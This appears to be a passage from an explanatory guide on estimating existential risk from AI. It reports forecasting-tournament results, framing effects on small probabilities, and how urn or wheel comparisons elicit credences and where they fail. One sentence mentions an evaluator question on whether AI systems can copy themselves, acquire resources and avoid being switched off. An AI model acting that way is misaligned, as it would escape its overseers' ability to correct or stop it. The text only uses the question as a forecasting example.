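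The organisers could not pay people for being right about extinction, so they gave cash prizes for the explanations and comments that teammates voted most useful, and bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. These payments reward effort and a good understanding of other people's opinions rather than correct forecasts about extinction.

The median answers for events by 2100 were as follows.

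| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| The same, caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

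The AI rows refer to deaths, so they leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The two groups agreed only about natural causes, where anyone can count past asteroid impacts. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything.

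Participants disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A few, almost all of them superforecasters, put the chance of human extinction at exactly zero. The published confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured the group's median, not how far individuals disagreed or how unsure each person was. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that these intervals look narrow. For superforecasters, the upper end of the interval for total extinction risk is only about twice the lower end.

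Selection probably explains part of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and existential risk is a prominent concern in that movement. People who doubt that extinction is worth discussing are also unlikely to spend months discussing it.

### Months of debate

Debate did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts into agreement. Before any discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are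 treated as independent, which they weren't after months of teamwork, and news about AI safety may have reassured the experts. The comparison is harder still because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In some unproductive exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would answer that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had discussed dozens of difficult questions in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and a reply could take more than a week.

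The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in 2023 under better conditions. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The institute reported that the "concerned" group put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. The two groups still didn't converge, although Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments well by the end.

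The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They had started about 25 percentage points apart, and the best single question they found would narrow that gap by only about one point in expectation. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics said a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

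The two groups were much closer on longer-range questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. So they disagreed largely about when such outcomes would happen, which becomes a more than hundredfold difference in estimated risk when the question ends in 2100.

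### Who was right about the short-range questions?

The tournament also included questions with nearer deadlines, partly to find out whether the most accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities they gave to the results AI models achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

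| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If one event given a 2.3% chance happened, that would prove little, since about one in 43 such events should happen even when the forecaster is well calibrated. Four surprises in the same direction are more serious, though they are not independent, because all four depend on how fast AI advances.

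The errors on climate technology went the other way. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the average participant did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

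The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of the participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. We therefore can't yet use track records to decide whether to believe 0.38% or 3%, though we may be able to later. Thirty-eight questions are a rough measure of skill, and Karger had predicted in 2024 that the results might be uninformative, because worried and unworried participants had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. Such forecasts can be similar even when people disagree about the long term, because the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

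Superforecasters' low estimates depend partly on their views about AI progress. When they had to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure somewhat, but it does not show that the experts' 3% is right, because someone can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether it kills everyone.

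Newer estimates do not settle whether the skill carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts currently put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute has also started a public dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks in near real time. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but no one knows how far this success extends to other kinds of question. An AI model could produce 3,000 forecasts in a day, which no human can. Using them to test its skill on catastrophes would still require finding 3,000 events that resemble one and waiting for the outcomes.

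### From 2% to one in thirty million

The most troubling result came from a side project in which the institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the same extinction questions that the tournament's participants had answered. The graduates' medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, lower than the original answer by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI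 fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

The researchers had changed both the way of writing the number and the examples beside it, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. When they removed the rarest examples in later work, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may have been badly calibrated, or may have only wanted to say that the risk was very low and chosen whatever number seemed to express that. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested separating the effects by showing some people rare events written as percentages and others common events written as "1 in X".

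The second set of answers is not necessarily the accurate one. Superforecasters and experts put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate for extinction from all causes, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times lower. The first form may have drawn people towards the middle of the percentage scale, and the second may have drawn them towards the odds of its comparison examples, such as those about lightning strikes and presidents.

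As of 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. An employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts had already formed careful opinions about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred, so someone should measure it.

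Researchers can test how people judge small probabilities by asking how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling refrigerator and comparing the answers with mortality statistics. The known rates replace the thousands of outcomes that would otherwise be needed to score the answers. In 2024 Karger said that early results from a few hundred people showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Such tests can show whether people can express a small probability properly, but whether they can estimate one for an event with no statistics behind it is a separate question.

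### Reading an intuitive 1% or 5%

Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that, as an optimist, she would lean towards a low risk, and then answered "maybe like 15%". She apparently meant the number to be reassuring, though many people would call it alarming.

An intuitive 1% may be just as hard to interpret. It is the smallest whole percentage above zero, so people could choose it for anything they consider possible but very unlikely, whether they would bet at 1 in 100 or at 1 in 10 million. A 5% could mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The survey shows that ordinary people's answers in this range can fall sharply when the form changes. It doesn't show that their real belief was lower, and they may not have had a belief precise enough to express as a number.

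Suppose Ben, who has never thought much about AI, puts the chance that it causes human extinction at 1%. He can rewrite this as 1 in 100 and compare it with an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, which is roughly as large. If he then decides extinction is far less likely and changes his answer to 1 in 100,000, his 1% was mostly a product of answering in percentages. He should also compare extinction with some common events and see whether he keeps the new answer. If he moves back toward 1%, he would report his belief more honestly as a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 than as either number.

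## How does comparing a catastrophe with a red ball from an urn produce a number?

Ben had trouble with his 1% because he had to turn a vague feeling into a number. In an urn comparison, he instead chooses between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the catastrophe happens, and the other pays if he draws a red ball from an urn with a known share of red balls. He picks the bet he prefers, changes the share of red balls, and picks again until he has no preference. The share of red balls at this indifference point is his credence.

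### Closing in on the indifference point

The event must be defined clearly enough to settle the bet. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means. "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask by what date, and whether a comfortable but permanent loss of control counts.

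Suppose Nadia has settled these points and chosen 2070 as the date. She can choose one of two free tickets, each with a $10,000 prize. The first wins if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The second wins if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Both pay on the same day, since otherwise she might choose the urn just to get her money sooner. She also has to imagine that the money would be as useful to her after a catastrophe as without one, which is hard to do.

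| Red balls in 100 | Nadia's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Urn | Her credence is below 50% |
| 10 | Urn | Below 10% |
| 3 | Catastrophe | Above 3% |
| 6 | Can't choose | Somewhere near 6% |

This is a search by bisection, in which each answer rules out part of the remaining range. Nadia doesn't have to halve the range exactly. She jumped from 50 to 10, for example, because the first choice was easy. If she halved the range every time and always had a clear preference, she would need at most seven questions to find her credence to the nearest percentage point.

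She tries two more urns to find the range in which she can't choose. With 8 red balls she prefers the urn, and with 4 she again can't choose. She can report a credence of about 6%, or somewhere between 3% and 8%.

In the blog post *Credence*, Andrew Critch, who helped create a calibration game, suggests a slower search. You start with a share of red balls at which you still prefer to bet on the event, and raise it gradually until you would rather bet on drawing red. For an event as unlikely as Nadia's, you would start with one red ball. But anchoring may lead someone who works up from 1 to stop too low, and someone who works down from 50 to stop too high. Searching once from each end would reveal the problem.

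### What the range means

Nadia isn't strictly indifferent throughout her range. An urn with 6 red balls gives her a better chance of the prize than one with 4, so the bet on the catastrophe can't be exactly as good as both. She has failed to find a preference, which might happen for two quite different reasons.

She may have a preference too faint to notice, as when someone holds two parcels and can't feel which is heavier. More thought might then narrow the range. Critch has this case in mind when he advises people to give the range, such as 85% to 95%, that they would expect to settle within if they "thought longer and harder".

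Or her evidence may not favour any one number. In a 2026 brief on AI risk, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 (17%), if the hidden sides are all blank, and 4 in 6 (67%), if they all have stars. You should clearly prefer betting on a star to betting on a red ball from an urn with 10% red, and prefer the urn if it has 70% red. With a percentage in between, you may have no reason to choose either bet, however long you think. Some philosophers would say that your credence is the whole range from 17% to 67%. Others would tell you to pick a number anyway, for instance by treating each hidden side as equally likely to have a star or be blank, which gives 42%.

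Nadia can learn more about her own case by repeating the urn comparison after reading more and thinking harder. If her range shrinks to between 5% and 6%, she probably had a preference that she was struggling to notice. If it stays between 3% and 8%, she should keep reporting the range.

Whatever its cause, this range isn't a confidence interval. It doesn't mean that the "true" risk has a 90% chance of lying between 3% and 8%, and it doesn't show how far new evidence would move her estimate. Critch compares a coin toss with the question of whether Joe is at a party, when you are about to phone him and ask. You might assign 50% to both and choose between urns in the same way, but you expect only your estimate about Joe to change within minutes. Critch suggests warning people when you expect your number to change soon.

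### Why the red share equals the credence

Let p be Nadia's credence in the catastrophe and r the share of red balls. Let W be the value she places on ending up with the prize, and L the value of ending up without it. The bet on the catastrophe is worth pW + (1 − p)L to her, and the bet on the urn is worth rW + (1 − r)L. The difference between them is

(p − r) × (W − L).

Nadia wants the prize, so W − L is positive. She therefore prefers the bet on the catastrophe when p is greater than r, prefers the urn when p is smaller, and is indifferent only when p = r.

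Her attitude to risk makes no difference. A cautious person and a gambler disagree about how much of a sure gain to give up for a chance of a bigger one, but neither ticket offers a sure gain. Each leads to either the prize or nothing, so she only has to compare the chances of winning. A larger prize increases W − L but doesn't change the point at which p = r.

Nadia only has to prefer a better chance of a prize to a worse chance of the same prize. She doesn't have to weigh outcomes by their exact probabilities. She might treat every 1% chance as though it were 5%, as people who buy lottery tickets may do. If she exaggerates the chances of winning both bets in the same way, she will still be indifferent between them when the real chances are equal.

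The argument works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. She must also trust the urn and have no ambiguity aversion, meaning she doesn't prefer known chances just because they are known. The value of the prize is the most obvious problem for a bet on the end of the world.

### Why not ask what she would pay?

A more familiar way to measure belief is to ask for a price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, call a bet fair for a person who would buy or sell it at the same price. That price divided by the prize is the person's betting rate. If every dollar were worth the same to Nadia and her credence were p, a ticket with prize S would be worth pS to her. She would buy it for anything less and sell it for anything more, so her betting rate would equal her credence.

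But for most people, an extra dollar matters less the more they already have. Suppose Nadia has $10,000 in savings and values every doubling of her wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. Her credence is 6% throughout. For simplicity, assume she learns the outcome right after she pays.

| Prize | Most she would pay for the ticket | Price ÷ prize | Indifference point with the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
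| $1,000 | $57 | 5.7% | 6% |
| $10,000 | $420 | 4.2% | 6% |
| $100,000 | $1,412 | 1.4% | 6% |

Anyone who inferred Nadia's credence from the price she would pay would think she became less worried as the prize grew. Selling distorts the estimate in the other direction. She would want at least $1,359 to sell the $10,000 ticket, because if the catastrophe happened she would have to pay out as much as she has in savings. That price suggests a credence of 13.6%. She would not be willing both to buy and to sell at any single price, so she has no betting rate for a prize of this size.

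Small stakes reduce the problem. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith considers a ticket that pays $100 in the event of AI doom, and says that someone who puts doom at 20% should value it at $20. If Nadia put doom at 20%, she would pay $19.92, an error of only eight cents. But people have little reason to think hard about sums this small. A real ticket might also not pay for decades, and its price would then depend on how much she minds waiting. Her wealth and caution don't affect the urn comparison, and neither does waiting, because both prizes arrive on the same day.

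People may also dislike betting itself. Critch found that many feel anxious even about imaginary bets, because losing in front of others is embarrassing, and that some think betting is immoral. He advises them to imagine that the bet is secret and that the winnings go to charity. This seems sensible for catastrophes too, since wanting to profit from one may feel especially ugly. It works only if both tickets would pay the same amount to the same charity.

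### From Ramsey to the probability wheel

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called betting a way to measure belief that is sound in principle but inexact, because money matters less to the rich and some people enjoy or dislike gambling itself.

Ramsey's solution was to measure how much people value things before measuring what they believe. He began with a proposition that a person doesn't care about and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose Ruth would be just as happy with a bicycle as with a coin toss for a holiday or nothing. If the holiday is worth 100 to her and nothing is worth 0, the bicycle must be worth 50. More choices of this kind fill in the scale. If she is then indifferent between something worth a for certain and a gamble that gives her something worth b if a claim is true and c if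 it is false, her credence in the claim is

p = (a − c) ÷ (b − c).

For example, if Ruth would be just as happy with the bicycle as with a holiday that she gets only if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is (50 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 50%. The method is elegant, but she has to answer many questions about her preferences before her credence can be calculated.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used prices instead. In the 1930s he defined a person's probability as the rate at which they would exchange a sure sum for a bet when an opponent decides which side they take. This gives them a reason to name a fair price, because the opponent can exploit one that is too high or too low. De Finetti also showed that an opponent can guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. If Ruth pays $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe and $95 for a ticket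 that pays $100 if there isn't, she has paid $105 for a guaranteed $100. But as a measure of credence, his prices have the same weakness as Nadia's unless the stakes are small.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed that you consider one event more probable than another if you would rather bet on it when both bets offer the same prize. One of his axioms requires you to make the same choice for any other prize you want. To turn this ranking into numbers, you compare the event with events that divide the possibilities finely, such as particular results of a long series of coin tosses. An urn of identical balls serves the same purpose and is easier to picture.

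Decision analysts turned the comparison into an interview technique. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) described how a group at the Stanford Research Institute questioned experts about uncertain quantities. One of the group's tools was the probability wheel, a disc with two coloured sectors whose sizes the interviewer can change. An engineer might choose between betting that a project will cost less than $5 million and betting that the pointer will land on orange. The interviewer then adjusts the orange sector until the engineer can't decide.

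The consultant Douglas Hubbard later popularised the method as the "equivalent bet test", using a dial like the one on the game show Wheel of Fortune. The writer Julia Galef described a version with marbles in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). The forum post *How the equivalent bet test actually works* uses a die. A die is easy to find, but it offers only five probabilities between impossible and certain, and the lowest, 1 in 6, is far too high for Nadia.

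People who estimate existential risk have used the same family of definitions. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI refers readers to a "footnote 4" for the meaning of his probabilities. He probably meant the fourth note of a report he had published seven months earlier, Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). There he says he would rather win $10,000 if a million billion arithmetic operations per second are enough, in principle, to match human performance than if they are not. That preference is what he means by calling the first possibility "more likely than not". Because the choice involves no urn, it shows only that his credence is above 50%. To express his original 5% for an existential catastrophe, he would need something like an urn with 5 red balls in 100.

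*A toy model for technological existential risk* uses a different kind of urn, in which each ball is a new technology and a black ball is one that destroys civilisation. Nobody knows how many black balls there are, and the problem is to estimate the danger from the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one yet. Nadia knows exactly what is in her urn, and its balls don't represent technologies.

### Is choosing better than being asked?

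Staël von Holstein and Matheson call the wheel an "indirect" technique because the interviewer infers a probability from the person's choices. In a "direct" technique, people state a probability or draw a curve themselves. Direct questions are faster, so the urn is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

The urn comparison doesn't offer new evidence about the catastrophe. *How the equivalent bet test actually works* describes its author's attempt to use the test on the claim that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. While choosing between bets, the author thought about which bet was more appealing and rarely about troops or politics. The post concludes that the test helps people describe a credence they already have but doesn't help them form one. This is one person's introspection, though it fits the derivation above, in which p is there from the start. If Nadia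 has never thought seriously about AI, the urn will accurately measure her opinion, but that opinion will still be uninformed.

A reader of the post suggested that a bet also helps because people confuse what is true with what they would like to be true, and the prize gives them something else to want. This could matter for catastrophes. Lina Khan answered "maybe like 15%" after explaining that she was an optimist. If she had been choosing between an urn and a bet on the catastrophe, optimism would have been a poor reason to give up the better chance of winning.

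*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* tested two ways of using comparisons to find out what people believe about an uncertain quantity. If the quantity were a date, the first method would fix the wheel's chance of winning at, say, 10% and change the year until the person had no preference between betting on the wheel and betting that the event happens by that year. The second would fix the year and change the wheel's chance of winning. The second method was slightly but consistently better. It gave more accurate and more precise answers, took slightly less time, and most participants preferred it. This mildly supports Nadia's procedure, which fixes the date at 2070 and changes the number of red balls. But both methods rely on comparisons, so the experiment can't show that either is better than asking for a probability directly.

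The Canadian intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel studied did learn to compare their answers with a wheel, but they also learned to do premortems and received repeated feedback, so their results don't isolate the effect of the wheel comparison either.

Interviewers can combine several techniques. In the sample interview in their manual, Staël von Holstein and Matheson collect initial estimates, add answers to questions about odds and the wheel, then answers from another indirect technique, and fit a single curve to them all. Nadia could similarly write down a direct answer before she starts with the urn. If she writes 15% and then finds her indifference point at 6%, one of the two answers misdescribes what she believes, and it isn't necessarily the 15%. She could ask herself whether she would give up a 15% chance of $10,000 for a bet on the catastrophe, and if she wouldn't, 15% was too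 high.

Carlsmith has a more philosophical reservation. If a credence simply is a pattern of choices between lotteries, then Nadia's "I'm at 6%" describes her betting behaviour, although she meant to say something about the future. It is also unclear which choices count and how consistent they have to be. Carlsmith therefore offers the lotteries only as a rough way to elicit credences. On this view, the urn measures a credence without defining it, and the measurement can be wrong. Carlsmith is less sympathetic to people who object that they don't bet, since the tickets are free and nobody has a reason to turn down a chance at $10,000.

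### An urn of a million balls

An urn of 100 balls can't represent a probability between 0% and 1%, such as the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. A probability wheel isn't much help, because a 1% sector is only 3.6 degrees wide and a 0.1% sector is barely visible. A bigger urn is the natural remedy. Ben, for example, might use one with a million balls to reconsider his 1% estimate for human extinction from AI.

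| Red balls in a million | Chance of red | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% (1 in 100) | Urn |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | Urn |
| 10 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | Extinction |
| 100 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Can't choose |

To split the range between 10 and 1,000, he tries 100, which is ten times the lower number and a tenth of the higher. The ordinary midpoint, 505, would be a poor choice because it is about fifty times the lower number but only about half the higher. Dividing the range by ratios is more efficient when probabilities could differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

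Ben's answer of about 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of the 1% he started with. He shouldn't accept it just because it came from a larger urn. The larger urn may have lowered his answer, as the "1 in X" form lowered the public's. He should also try the urn of 100. If he prefers the bet on extinction to an urn with one red ball in 100, he has contradicted his first choice in the table, where the urn offered the same chance.

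A million balls are also hard to picture. Marbles one centimetre across would fill a box a little under a metre on each side, with Ben's 100 red ones scattered through it. He could instead imagine an urn of 100 balls, one of them red, and ask how surprised he would be to draw the red ball twice in a row, putting it back in between. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of drawing it three times in a row is 1 in a million.

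Ben has less motivation to work out his preference as the probabilities get smaller. A 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $10,000 is worth about a dollar, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is worth about ten cents. The size of the prize cancels out in the derivation, but a person choosing between these two chances has only about ninety cents at stake and may not think hard about which he prefers. Because the prize is hypothetical, Ben could imagine a much larger one.

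Even a million balls may be too few. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. Representing the lowest estimate with a single red ball would take a hundred thousand of Ben's boxes.

The urn comparison stops measuring anything when probabilities are extremely small. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person reluctantly answers 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times larger, though the person has learned nothing in between. An urn with 10⁵⁰ balls would hold roughly one for every atom in the Earth, and no one can feel the difference between drawing a single red ball from that urn and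 drawing one from an urn with 10⁴⁰ balls.

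## What goes wrong when the bet is on the end of the world?

To bet on a catastrophe, Nadia had to imagine that $10,000 would be as useful to her afterwards as in a world that survives. If she can't, her indifference point will understate her credence, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Ambiguity aversion can lower it further. Having her also bet against the catastrophe can reveal ambiguity aversion, but it won't reveal that she treated the prize as worthless, because her two answers will still look consistent.

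### A prize nobody can spend

Let the prize be worth 1 to Nadia if the world survives and k if the catastrophe happens, and let losing be worth 0 either way. Her credence is p and the share of red balls is r. The ticket on the catastrophe wins only in a catastrophe, so it is worth pk to her. The urn ticket wins with chance r whatever happens to the world, so it is worth r(pk + 1 − p). She is indifferent when the two are equal:

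r = pk / (1 − p(1 − k)).

If the prize keeps its full value, k is 1 and r equals p, as in the original comparison. If her credence is 20% and the prize would keep only a tenth of its value, r = 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. An interviewer who took r for her credence would get a figure about eight times too low.

| Value of the prize in a catastrophe (k) | Indifference point if her credence is 20% | Credence behind an indifference point of 6% |
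|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 86% |
| 0 | 0% | none fits |

The last column is the worrying one. Nadia reported about 6%, and if she had discounted the prize without noticing, her real credence could be almost anything above that. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

r/(1 − r) = k × p/(1 − p).

The odds she appears to give are her real odds multiplied by k, so halving k halves them.

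How far the urn comparison misstates a person's credence depends on which catastrophes she has in mind. Ruth puts an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 12%, but only 3 points of that are extinction. If money kept its full value in the other 9 points and was worthless in the extinctions, k would be 0.75 and her indifference point would be about 9.3%. That is her credence in a catastrophe given that she will be able to spend the prize, but she was asked for her overall credence, which is 12%. Money could even be worth more than usual after some catastrophes, such as one where AI systems ran the economy and nobody could earn a wage, but shops still took cash. Then k would be above 1 and her indifference point would be higher than her credence.

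In a bet on extinction alone, k is 0. Ben's indifference point for human extinction was 100 red balls in a million. He should have strictly preferred an urn with even a single red ball, because it gave him some chance of a prize he could use. He didn't, so he must have been imagining a prize that survives extinction, or ignoring the prize and comparing the two chances directly. Either would be a good way to answer, but his choices don't show how well he did it.

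### What choices alone cannot reveal

Economists say that a person has state-dependent utility when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which it arrives, a difficulty that extends well beyond doomsday bets. A person with a credence of 6% and a k of 1 makes the same choices between these tickets as one with a credence of 39% and a k of 0.1. Even a larger prize won't make their choices differ if k stays the same, because those choices depend on the product of belief and value.

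Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state of the world. One unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units in state 2. They use the example to examine a rule for minimising the worst possible loss, but it also applies to urn comparisons. Suppose a woman thinks the two states equally likely and values the first currency the same in both. When she bets on state 1, her indifference point is 50% if the prize is in the first currency and 20% if it is in the second. An observer who doesn't know which currency has a constant value to her can't tell which number is her credence.

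Savage's approach avoids the problem by assuming that a prize is equally good in every state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler drop this assumption but keep the rest of Savage's framework. They find that a person's preferences then fit more than one set of probabilities. They offer an economic argument for picking one set, but the person's choices don't determine which one.

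Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that a person's utilities can affect the elicited probability by routes other than the payoffs of the elicitation. Nadia's savings are a plausible example. If a catastrophe would wipe them out but leave her alive, $10,000 would be worth more to her after the catastrophe than if it hadn't happened, whatever the ticket's terms.

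In 1961 the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence the event they are betting on. Such a person wants to know the stakes before acting, because she will try harder to bring about an outcome when more depends on it. We can then learn things about her beliefs from her efforts that we couldn't learn from a passive bet. This doesn't solve the problem in general, and it does little for Nadia, who has almost no influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe.

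Another solution is to also ask people about hypothetical lotteries in which known chances determine the state of the world as well as the prize. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use this extra information to derive probabilities and utilities together, without assuming any link between a person's preferences in different states. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two such systems and finds that one depends on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while a developed version of Karni and Schmeidler's system does guarantee one.

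Nadia could use the same idea to estimate her k. Suppose everyone knows that a fair coin will decide whether the catastrophe happens. Her credence is then 50%, and the formula reduces to r = k/(1 + k). If she is indifferent at 9 red balls in 100, her k is about 0.1, and her real-world indifference point of 2.4% corresponds to a credence of about 20%. But if her k is really 0.05, the same 2.4% means 33%, and if it is 0.2, it means 11%. Her corrected credence therefore depends heavily on k, which is also hard to estimate because she has to imagine how she would bet if a coin really decided the outcome.

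*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for people whose preferences depend on which event occurs but otherwise follow expected utility theory. The problem may therefore be solvable for ordinary events, but no experimenter can pay a participant after extinction.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ambiguity aversion would distort the comparison even if the prize never lost value. The standard demonstration goes back to the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. In the version Bricet describes, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

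No credence fits both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red should think the unknown urn gives less than a 50% chance of red. Someone who also prefers the known urn when betting on black should think the unknown urn gives less than a 50% chance of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" rather than a simple mistake. He held that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's rules in such cases nor wish to. He also concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from these choices, even approximately, which is a problem for a method that infers a probability from choices with an urn.

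AI is much more like the unknown urn than the known one. Nadia may feel that she knows too little about it to bet either way, or worry that better-informed people would find her choice foolish. With an urn of 6 red balls, she knows her chance of winning. She might therefore prefer a bet with known chances to both a bet on catastrophe and a bet against it, without thinking either bet especially unlikely to win.

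She might not. Most of the hundreds of experiments on Ellsberg's basic set-up concern gains with middling chances. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that many economic theories apply ambiguity aversion to unlikely events and to losses, where people may behave differently. Many people seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely. A bet that pays $10,000 if AI causes a catastrophe is an unlikely gain for anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely.

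*Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* suggests why. Besides ambiguity aversion, its survey found "a-insensitivity", a tendency to treat uncertain events as closer to fifty-fifty than the person's own beliefs imply, and so to give extreme events too much weight. Suppose this moves Nadia's answers a fifth of the way towards 50%. A credence of 6% would then produce an indifference point of 14.8%. Ambiguity aversion would lower that number, which could make both distortions hard to detect. The survey also found that people with more a-insensitivity were less likely to own stocks or a business, so the measurements are related to decisions people make outside the survey.

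### Betting on both sides

Nadia can check for ambiguity aversion by repeating the comparison with a ticket that wins if AI does *not* cause a catastrophe by 2070. Without distortion, her indifference points for the two tickets should add up to 100%. Suppose she is indifferent at 6 red balls for the catastrophe and 84 for no catastrophe. These add up to 90%, so she is giving up 10 percentage points in total to avoid unknown chances.

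If ambiguity aversion only ever lowers an answer, her credence in a catastrophe lies between 6% and 16%. The exact figure depends on how the 10 points divide between the two tickets. An even split gives 11%, while scaling both answers up in proportion gives 6 ÷ 90, or 6.7%. She can tell from the test that something is wrong, but not how to correct it.

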